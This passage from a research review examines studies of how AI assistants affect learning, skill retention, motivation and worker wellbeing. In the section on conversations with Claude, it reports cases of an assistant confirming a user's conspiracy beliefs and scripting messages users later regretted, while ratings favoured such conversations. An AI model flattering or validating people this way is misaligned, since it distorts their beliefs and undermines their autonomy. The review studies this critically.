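In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in a similar trial with AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested two assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The plain one worked much like ChatGPT. The guarded one was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer, and teachers supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

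An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the procedure. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered. The students then practised on a set of problems, using either one of the assistants or only their books and notes, depending on which group the team had assigned their class to. Afterwards, they took a closed-book exam with similar problems. Practice and exam both counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try.

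The table adds the estimated effect of each assistant to the average score of the classes that used only books and notes. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain assistant | 0.42 (48% higher) | 0.27 (17% lower) |
| Guarded assistant | 0.65 (127% higher) | 0.32 (no clear difference) |

The plain assistant lowered exam scores by about 0.2 SD. Its results match the first two predictions of the hypothesis, and the guarded assistant supports the fourth, since the same model did no measurable harm under different instructions. Students more than doubled their practice scores with the guarded assistant, but they did no better on the exam than those who had worked from a textbook.

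Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the plain assistant as a crutch. Its errors could also have harmed learning, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the team sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" But if wrong answers had misled students, the harm should have been largest on exam problems that resembled the ones GPT-4 got wrong, and the team found little sign of this.

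The paper's fitted equation implies a loss of about 0.055 points at GPT-4's average error rate and 0.035 points on problems it always answered correctly, so errors may have caused roughly a third of the harm. The estimate of the remaining loss is too imprecise to rule out chance. Comparing the guarded assistant with the plain one can't settle the matter, because the guarded one both had the right answers and withheld them.

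### When the AI is always right

Liu and colleagues removed this problem by giving a newer model, GPT-5, the solution to every exercise in advance. They recruited American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, half the participants worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the team treated skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

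| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The team excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed 26% of the people working alone but only 3% of those with AI, because even people who couldn't do fractions could ask GPT-5 for the answers. So the people left in the group working alone were better at fractions to begin with than those left in the AI group. In the second experiment, the team excluded people based on a short test that everyone took before getting help, and the gap between the groups fell from 17 percentage points to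 6.

That smaller gap is about 0.2 SD, the same as the loss in the Turkish exam. The match may be a coincidence, because the two trials had very different participants, stakes and lengths. Still, the harm occurred even with a model that was always right, which makes it less likely that GPT-4's mistakes were the main cause in Turkey.

The evidence that people give up sooner is weaker. The difference in skipping could be due to chance in the larger fractions experiment, though it was clear in the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have watched an AI solve problems in seconds start to find ordinary effort unreasonably slow, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. A simpler possibility is that participants were irritated. They had just lost a useful tool and their payment was fixed, so some may have seen no reason to bother with three more problems.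 Irritation is a less likely explanation for the Turkish results, because that exam counted towards students' grades.

After the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The 12% who had not used the AI solved 89%. The AI can hardly have improved the scores of people who did not use it, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start, although this did not show in their results on the three easy pretest problems. The same may be true of some of the people who asked for hints.

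Self-selection also affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles and simulated AI help. Participants asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. The researchers link the weaker learning to help that replaced people's own reasoning, but people who find the puzzles hard are also the most likely to ask for help.

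### Learning a new programming tool

Workers often have to learn something new to finish a task, and their employer usually cares more about the deadline than the learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recreated this situation with 52 programmers who had used Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a library (a ready-made collection of code) for running several operations at once.

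The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half could also use a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Afterwards, they all took a quiz without AI.

Programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who had not, a gap of 0.74 SD. On a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 23rd. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could be from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. But everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

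The quiz gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Many of the additional errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to understand it before they could continue. This fits the part of the hypothesis about people learning from getting stuck.

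Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
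| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The first and fourth groups both let the assistant write the code, but their scores differ by 47 points. A few follow-up questions, taking less than five minutes, may be enough to preserve learning, but the groups may not be comparable. The top group had only two people, and participants in all six groups chose their own way of working. Curious programmers ask more questions and also learn more from the answers. Similarly, the people who kept asking the AI to fix things may have scored lowest because they were already struggling.

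In a comparison with few participants, people who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but learned no more. This suggests that time and effort do not help unless the person is also thinking about the problem.

The participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish as quickly as possible, so they had little reason to learn Trio. Employees who will need it again next week may take more care to learn it. But people may struggle to avoid using AI even when they mean to. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite a stricter warning.

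An observational study suggests that similar differences appear over years of practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached one of two elite competitions. The researchers infer that the elite programmers used AI in addition to practising, while many others used it instead. Their data can't show whether AI slowed the ordinary users down or whether people who were already improving slowly turned to AI.

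### Motivation after the AI has gone

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues tested part of the third prediction, which concerns how people feel about their work, in four experiments with 3,500 participants, according to Braun's (2025) Fortune report, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*. People wrote a Facebook post, an email or a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for their first task and then did a second one without it, while others did both alone. Among those who had used ChatGPT, intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20% when they went back to working alone. Shen and Tamkin add that the improvement in writing quality did not carry over to the later task.

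The researchers attribute the loss of motivation to a loss of control, since someone who lets ChatGPT write a performance review gives up the judgements that made the task interesting. Contrast could also explain it. The second task may have seemed dull only because the first had been so easy, just as Brickman and colleagues expected ordinary pleasures to seem dull to lottery winners. In that case, the boredom might disappear after a day or two without AI, or people might stop doing such tasks alone.

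In a later experiment, Yidan Yin and colleagues recruited about 270 people who worked in human resources, communications and management, according to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. They told some to write by hand, some to develop their own ideas with AI and some to copy and paste its answers. Everyone then did a second writing task without AI.

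Copying and pasting from AI raised people's enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result by up to 29% compared with writing by hand. It also lowered their sense of ownership by nearly 20%, and lowered both their confidence that they could do the task without AI and their sense that the work was meaningful by nearly 10%. Confidence and meaning were still lower after the second task, when people who had copied and pasted were also 21% less satisfied with what they had written than those who had always worked by hand. People who had developed their own ideas with AI felt much the same as people who had written alone.

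Yin's team assigned people to different ways of using AI, so their results are better evidence that the way people use it matters than the comparison between groups in the programming study. But people who had to paste in text they did not write also lost the choice of how to work. Someone who chooses to let AI write a routine memo may not feel any less capable. The split between enjoyment and meaning also appears in research on unemployment, where people had fairly pleasant days but rated their lives lower. An employer who asked staff only whether they liked the new tool would have missed the loss of meaning from copying and pasting.

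Several smaller findings support these results. *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), reports that using AI reduced meaning and ownership among 408 participants, though less among those satisfied with their jobs. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* finds that giving people a passive role early in a creative task can lower both their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that the harm may be greater for better writers. The slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues suggests that some of the loss comes from knowing that the achievement belongs to someone or something else. An assistant that taught people well would not necessarily prevent that part of the loss.

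### Feeling competent and being competent

People who disagree about how AI affects skill are often talking about different outcomes. The same student may solve more problems with AI, solve fewer without it, and feel cleverer than before. The table lists these outcomes separately for the main experiments.

| Study | Model | Work with AI | Work alone afterwards | Confidence, interest or persistence |
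|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain assistant | GPT-4 | Much better | Worse | Did not notice having learned less |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded assistant | GPT-4 | Much better | No clear change | Wrongly believed they had done better |
| Braun, on Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT | Better | No lasting gain | Less motivated and more bored |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | No clear gain in speed | Worse | Enjoyed the task but felt they had learned less |
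| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Better | Worse | Gave up more often in two of three experiments |

The Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned, but the programmers judged their own learning correctly. A few of the programmers said they felt lazy or regretted not reading the generated code more closely. Adults who have taught themselves many programming tools probably have a better idea of what learning one feels like. A student who has just filled a page with correct solutions has no such sign that they haven't learned the material.

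Researchers at Middlesex University surveyed 1,923 people in Canada and the United States and found that those who relied heavily on AI reported less confidence in their own reasoning, according to The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026). About six in ten respondents said that AI did most of the thinking. People who already doubt their reasoning may rely on AI more, so the survey can't show which came first.

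For wellbeing, feeling competent may matter most. In Deci and Ryan's theory, competence is an experience, so someone who always has AI at hand and feels effective with it might satisfy that need even if they could no longer do the work alone. Few of us feel less capable because we need a calculator for long division. This is the most serious objection to treating every fall in unaided performance as harm.

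The objection is weaker where the person still has to check the AI's work. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging because programmers need it to find mistakes in AI-written code, and debugging was the skill that suffered most. Using AI well may therefore depend on being able to program without it. Liu and colleagues make the related point that few adults need fractions, but a child who can't handle them will struggle with algebra.

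An employer may not notice the loss for a long time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can easily see what people produce with AI, which depends largely on skills they already have, but that it is much harder to see whether people are learning new ones. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, only that the usual data would not show it if it were.

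### Help that teaches

In some experiments, AI help improved people's skills. The paper *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 trial with 274 learners. Mathematics scores rose by 17% for people given hints written by ChatGPT and by 1.85% for people given no help. Learners gained less from hints written by human tutors than from ChatGPT's, though the difference could be due to chance.

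This trial and the Turkish one had different comparison groups, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The Turkish students who practised without AI had just had a lesson on the topic and could consult their notes and textbook. Someone who gets stuck on a problem with no help learns very little, so almost any decent explanation is an improvement. AI may therefore do the most good where people have no teacher, and the most harm where it replaces practice that was already working.

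AI can also increase motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes Iranian students of English who became more motivated and wrote more accurately with help from ChatGPT. It also describes an eight-week programme in which Chinese university students used Duolingo, a language-learning app, and related AI tools, and felt more in control, less anxious and more confident. These are gains in the needs that AI should weaken if the hypothesis is right, and they lasted longer than the 15 minutes that Liu and colleagues studied.

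These studies refute the broader claim that AI help harms skill and motivation whatever form it takes, but they don't refute the hypothesis, because Duolingo is not task-maximizing. It gives learners exercises to do rather than finished translations. Some of the enthusiasm may come from novelty or from the researchers' attention.

Better models don't seem to solve the problem by themselves. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference in students' results between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4. The researchers suggest that teaching rarely needs more than the older model could do. But a better model is more tempting to someone who wants to avoid learning, since it can complete more of the work. Even the newest experiment here used GPT-5, which has since been overtaken, so it understates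 how much people can now hand over.

### Agents that do the whole task

An AI agent carries out a task with many steps by itself, such as writing and testing a program, while the person only gives instructions and accepts the result. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had to come up with questions, which made some of them reread the instructions and think. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm because the user has even less to do.

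A comparison of a coding agent with a copilot, which suggests code while the programmer types, offers some support. The newsletter writer Lizzie reports in *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* that the agent roughly halved people's effort, and that they noticed how much time they spent waiting. "I'm just kind of sitting there," one of them said. A reader commented on the newsletter that 55% of participants disagreed that they understood what the agent had produced. The same people reported less mental strain.

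People can also put the time an agent saves into more demanding work. Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026), in *More Than Productivity?*, followed 2,305 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub for 33 weeks, before and after the site introduced a coding agent in May 2025. Developers who delegated work to the agent took on more exploratory tasks without doing less of their routine work. They also moved into roles with more initiative and oversight.

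If that is typical, agents may move people's choices to a higher level instead of removing them. Anthropic finds a similar division of labour in records of how people use Claude Code, its own coding agent, with people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. Choosing the goal is a large part of autonomy, and giving good instructions is a skill people can improve. But the GitHub study measured what developers did, not whether they enjoyed it or what they could still do alone. Most of them presumably learned to program before the agent existed, so their experience is a poor guide for someone who starts now and delegates from the first day.

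### Paying to avoid chores

Handing over a task can also make people happier. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues surveyed 6,271 people in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands for *Buying time promotes happiness*. Those who paid others to do time-consuming tasks were more satisfied with their lives. Dunn told Medical Xpress (2017) that the link held after allowing for income and that richer and poorer people benefited alike.

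People who organize their lives well may be both happier and more likely to hire a cleaner, so the team also ran an experiment. Sixty working adults spent $40 on something that saved them time one weekend and $40 on an object another weekend. They were happier after the time-saving purchase. The experiment was small and concerned a single purchase, and participants almost certainly knew what they had bought, but the result agrees with the survey.

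No AI was involved, but a task-maximizing AI that orders the groceries does much the same as a paid helper. The hypothesis does not apply well to such cases, because few people hope to grow by doing chores like scrubbing the oven, and people who choose which chores to give up are exercising autonomy. An assistant that insisted on teaching its user to do these chores would be a nuisance.

Learning often feels like a chore. To a 14-year-old, a page of fractions can be as tedious as washing dishes, and the 61% of Liu's participants who asked for answers treated it as a chore. Disliking a task is therefore a poor guide to whether handing it over will do harm. It helps to ask whether the person will need the skill later, including to check the AI's work, or would be sorry to lose it.

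Unlike the survey on buying time, hardly any experiments with AI measure life satisfaction, and few last more than weeks. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after they lost access to the AI, Shen and Tamkin's study took about an hour, and the Turkish trial consisted of four sessions in one term. Experiments this short can't show whether the harm fades after a night's sleep or builds up over ten years, and either might happen. Researchers can follow doctors and other people who already work with AI for longer, but without random assignment.

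The result on chores may also not apply to a society with little necessary work. Dunn and her colleagues explain it by time pressure, since many working adults feel they never have enough time. Having someone else clean gives a nurse a free evening after a double shift, but a nurse who has lost her job already has her evenings free and may have few tasks left that anyone depends on her to do.

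## Studies of workers and users where AI is already in use

Outside experiments, AI use is not random. Someone whose employer bought an AI system, or who asks a chatbot for advice at midnight, may differ from others in ways that also affect wellbeing.

### Job satisfaction among people who use AI

In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) analysed a survey of 5,742 wage earners that Finland's national statistics office ran in 2023. Respondents reported whether their workplaces used AI, such as chatbots, machine translation or speech recognition. About 71% said no, 19% said that colleagues used it, and 9% worked with it themselves.

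The survey measured job satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. It measured work engagement, a more energetic state than satisfaction, with three statements such as "I am enthusiastic about my work". The table shows the results in standard deviations. The adjusted columns compare people of similar age, health and education in similar jobs.

| Group | Job satisfaction | Job satisfaction, adjusted | Engagement | Engagement, adjusted |
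|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues use AI | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Uses AI personally | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.25 | +0.12 |
| AI is essential to their work | +0.21 | +0.16 | +0.46 | +0.36 |

The first two rows compare people with employees in workplaces without AI, and the third compares people with everyone who does not use AI. In the adjusted columns, only the engagement figures for the last two groups are statistically significant.

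Most of the apparent advantage in job satisfaction disappears in the fairer comparison. Managers and professionals use AI far more than drivers or cleaners do, and would probably be more satisfied with their jobs even if they didn't use it. Bryson and colleagues conclude that AI use is not systematically linked to job satisfaction, but warn that the survey includes few users. For people who use AI personally, the adjusted difference could be anywhere from −0.04 to +0.17 SD. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but a large average harm is unlikely unless the comparison is still unfair in some way.

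The engagement result is harder to interpret. Only about 100 people said it was totally true that AI was essential to their work. When the team also adjusted for support from supervisors, relations with colleagues and opportunities to develop, personal users no longer had an advantage and the intensive users' advantage fell to 0.19 SD. If good employers both look after their staff and buy AI, the adjustment is right and AI does little for engagement. But if AI gives people new opportunities to develop, the adjustment removes part of its benefit.

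### How selection can hide harm or benefit

Suppose that using AI lowers job satisfaction by 0.2 SD, and that employers give it first to people with interesting jobs, who were already 0.2 SD more satisfied than everyone else. A survey would then find users and non-users equally satisfied, despite the harm. A survey could also miss a benefit if struggling companies, whose workers were already less satisfied, adopted AI first to cut costs. Adjusting for occupation and education removes only part of this problem, because a clerk who volunteers to try a new tool probably differs from a colleague with the same job title and education who avoids it.

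Surveys of employees also miss the people AI may have hurt most. A translator who loses her job to a machine would not appear in the Finnish results, which cover only wage earners. An employee who hates working with AI may have moved to a company that does not use it, where his answers would count in the comparison group.

A German panel study avoids part of the problem. Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, followed workers from 2000 to 2020 and compared those in occupations exposed to AI with the rest. In an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023), they explain that they classified people by their first occupation in the data, so later enthusiasm for AI could not affect which group someone was in. The two groups' wellbeing had followed similar paths before AI became widely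 available, which makes the comparison more credible.

The published study found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health. Exposed workers' health and satisfaction with their health may have improved, perhaps because their work became less physically demanding. But many people in an exposed occupation never use AI, so averaging over the whole occupation dilutes any effect, good or bad. The data also end about two years before ChatGPT launched, so they cover older forms of AI, and few of the workers studied had access to AI that could write a report.

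*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a more recent study of over 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, found a weak link between exposure to AI at work and lower life satisfaction and financial security. Its definition of exposure included software that allocates tasks to workers or tracks them, whereas the Finnish survey gave examples such as translation tools and chatbots. That may be why the results differ, since employees can choose when to use a translation tool but not when a tracking system monitors them. The researchers had expected AI to harm employees by making them feel threatened, but found no good evidence for this.

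Bryson and colleagues also review studies of Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. In one, satisfaction rose more after ChatGPT's release in occupations with moderate exposure to AI than in those with low or high exposure. This is plausible, because a little AI may remove the dull tasks while a lot may remove the interesting ones. But people choose whether to post a review, and the researchers inferred exposure from occupations without knowing who used AI.

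### Fear of being replaced

The Finnish survey is a rough check on Gans's model, in which a capable machine can make a job less satisfying even if nobody uses it. In 2023, 15.5% of people who used AI at work thought that technology might soon replace their contribution, compared with 13.0% of those whose colleagues used it and 5.4% of those in workplaces without it. People who felt this threat were 0.2 to 0.3 SD less satisfied with their jobs than people in workplaces without AI who did not feel it.

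This fits the model, but causation could also run the other way, since people who are unhappy at work may expect the worst. The question also doesn't separate worry about losing the wage from worry that a machine could do the work as well, and someone may have only the first.

The share of Finnish employees who feared replacement barely changed as AI improved, from 7.9% in 2018 to 7.8% in 2023. However, the statistics office switched from face-to-face interviews to an online questionnaire between the surveys, which may have affected the answers. Bryson and colleagues also traced the 2018 respondents through official registers. Those who had feared replacement were no more likely than others to change occupation or return to education by 2023, and were more likely to lose their jobs only in the pandemic year of 2020.

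The researchers suggest that Finland's strong unions and generous benefits soften the shock of new technology. If so, the results may not apply to countries where losing a job also means losing health insurance. ETLA's *AI Has a Neutral or Even Positive Association with the Well-Being* (2026), a brief on the same research, acknowledges that the patterns may change as more people use AI.

### Industrial robots and the basic psychological needs

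None of these surveys asked directly about the needs in Deci and Ryan's theory. The closest large-scale test is a study of factory robots. *Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) combined surveys of European workers from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with records of the number of robots per 10,000 workers in each industry. The data cover 14 industries in 20 countries. The workers reported how meaningful their work felt, how much autonomy they had, how competent they felt and how well they got on with others.

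Industries that buy many robots may differ from others in other ways, so the team used an instrumental-variable method, as the studies of pension ages did. Doubling the number of robots per worker lowered average ratings of meaning by 0.9% and autonomy by 1%. Ratings of competence and relatedness seemed to fall too, but those results depended more on how the team analysed the data.

These effects are small, but robot numbers grew by 389% on average between 2005 and 2020. Nikolova and colleagues calculate that if the food industry had as many robots per worker as the car industry, which has about 7.5 times as many, meaning would fall by 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5%. They appear to have multiplied the effect of one doubling by 7.5. But a 7.5-fold rise is slightly less than three doublings, so if every doubling has the same effect, both falls would be under 3%.

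Workers with repetitive tasks lost the most autonomy. Among people who worked with computers, the losses of autonomy, competence and relatedness disappeared. Nikolova and colleagues attribute this to these workers being in control of the machine. Another possibility is that people who use computers in a factory tend to be planners and engineers, whose daily work never depended on the robots.

Meaning, by contrast, fell by about the same amount whatever people's tasks and skills. If that is right, control over a machine may protect people's autonomy but not their feeling that their work matters. That feeling may depend more on being needed, as Danaher and Gans would expect.

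Other research on robots is mixed. Nikolova and colleagues cite American studies in which robots reduced workplace injuries but worsened mental health. Two teams used the same German panel, and one found that robots harmed mental health while the other found no effect. A Norwegian study found that robots made local workers more afraid of being replaced and less satisfied with their jobs, especially the low-skilled. But some of the jobs most open to automation were already unpleasant. In American and European data, workers in occupations that computer-controlled equipment could automate were unhappy because the work was monotonous and felt meaningless, rather than because they feared replacement.

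Robots may be a poor guide to conversational AI. An industrial robot does one movement at a fixed speed, and the people around it have to keep up. A chatbot responds when asked, and a worker can ignore its answer, much like the computers that seemed to protect people's autonomy. But robots mostly took over lifting, welding and packing, whereas a chatbot can write, plan and diagnose, which people train for years to do and take pride in. Chatbots could therefore harm competence and meaning more than robots did, even if they harm autonomy less.

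The effect of AI on workers' wellbeing will depend a lot on how employers use it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to find the weak point in her argument is in charge of it. If her firm had an AI draft forty contracts a day and gave her six minutes to check each one, the AI would set her pace much as a robot does.

### Colonoscopy doctors working without AI

In the experiments on skill, the people who did worse after using AI were mostly learning or practising something basic. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether experienced specialists can lose a skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds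 at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They were in a trial that used the software on only some days, so doctors still did some examinations without it. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They also reported the results from days when the AI was on.

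| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 6 fewer patients per 100 than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for 28 years on average. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

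The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. For example, Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Hurried doctors may look less carefully, and the team had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. The additional patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

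The last row of the table strengthens this objection. In 20 randomized trials elsewhere, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had only lost the ability to work alone, they should have matched or beaten their old rate with the AI on. Their rate was lower than before even then, though the difference could be due to chance. If the drop was real, either relying on AI had made them less attentive with or without it, or something about the patients or the workload had changed.

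Budzyń and colleagues read the same figures differently. They suggest that doctors in earlier trials may also have got worse on the days without AI, which would have made AI look more useful than it was.

The drop was also very uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The clinic with the highest rate at the start had the largest fall. The researchers acknowledge that results like these could reflect an unusually good few months followed by ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but these were too rare for a reliable comparison.

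Other doctors are less worried. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal" that doctors learn from AI over time. The Polish study is a good reason to test for deskilling but weak evidence of its size. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Introducing AI in randomly chosen clinics months before others would also supply the missing comparison group.

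### Conversations in which people hand over judgment

Losing a skill does not always make a person less able to run their own life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They are concerned about conversations with AI that lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. The last two are failures of autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense.

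The team analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers worked from summaries. One model discarded conversations with little relevance, and a second rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-step scale.

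Conversations seldom reveal what people did next or what they truly value, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. They looked for three patterns:

- Distorted beliefs: for example, a user suspects that relatives and officials are conspiring to follow them, and the assistant confirms it.
- Borrowed judgments: a user asks whether a partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict without further thought.
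- Delegated actions: a user has the assistant write every message to someone they are dating, and sends the messages word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common when people talked about their personal lives. They appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

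How reassuring this is depends on how often people use AI. If severe distortion of beliefs were spread evenly, someone who had 20 conversations a week would meet a case about every 15 months. It is more likely to affect a small group repeatedly, but Sharma and colleagues examined conversations separately and could not follow users over time. They estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them.

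Evidence of harm that had already happened was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some told the assistant they regretted sending a message it had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because few people who regret taking a chatbot's advice will tell it.

The users mostly asked for this kind of help, requesting verdicts and scripts. They usually accepted what they got and rarely objected. Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

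A company that judges an assistant by its ratings has a serious problem, because the people the assistant has misled most successfully may be among its satisfied customers. Similarly, in an experiment by Yin's team, copying from AI made a task more enjoyable and less meaningful. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, and users might have liked a more careful answer just as much. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 prompts written to invite unhealthy reliance, the model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged answers that foster such reliance.

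In a separate sample of 500,000 rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of the rise, since the rate also grew within those topics. The researchers could not identify the cause. New versions of Claude may have contributed, and users may have become more willing to confide in it. Users may also have complained less as Claude made fewer ordinary mistakes, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings.

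We also don't know what these people would have done without AI. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner might otherwise have had better advice, worse advice or none. In about a quarter of the conversations showing heavy reliance on the assistant, the user had no working support from other people. For these users, losing the assistant could be worse than depending on it. The records can show that people hand over personal decisions to AI and that some regret it, but not how many are worse off because of it.

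### What workers want to keep

Researchers can also ask people directly what they want AI to do. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks done on a computer, and participants rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. They first considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. They then rated how much they would want AI to do the whole task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

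Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of tasks, giving them an average rating above the midpoint. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, followed by repetitiveness. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed and tasks whose loss might put them out of work, though both links were weak.

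In arts, design and media, workers leaned towards automation for only 17.1% of tasks. Some said they would welcome help with project management and other tedious parts of the job, but not with creating the work itself. We would expect this distinction from the research on paying to avoid chores.

Shao and colleagues also asked workers how involved they wanted to be when AI helps with a task, on a five-step scale from no human involvement to constant involvement. The middle step, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Editors were the only occupation that wanted constant involvement in most tasks.

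Some workers may have underestimated what AI could do, and others may have overstated their own importance for fear of losing their jobs. But an employer who follows the experts would remove people from many tasks they want to share with AI, and the gap should widen as AI improves. The software that people build and use doesn't closely match workers' wishes either. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use around the start of 2025. The team also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to tasks, and 41% of those matched were working on tasks that workers had little wish to automate.

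The sample came largely from online platforms for freelancers and survey participants, who may be more comfortable with technology than most workers. The responses date from early 2025, when AI agents could do much less than they can now. Later surveys have asked broader questions. The workers in Jacobs's survey who mainly valued purpose, learning or contributing would lose something if AI took the wrong tasks, even if they kept their salary.

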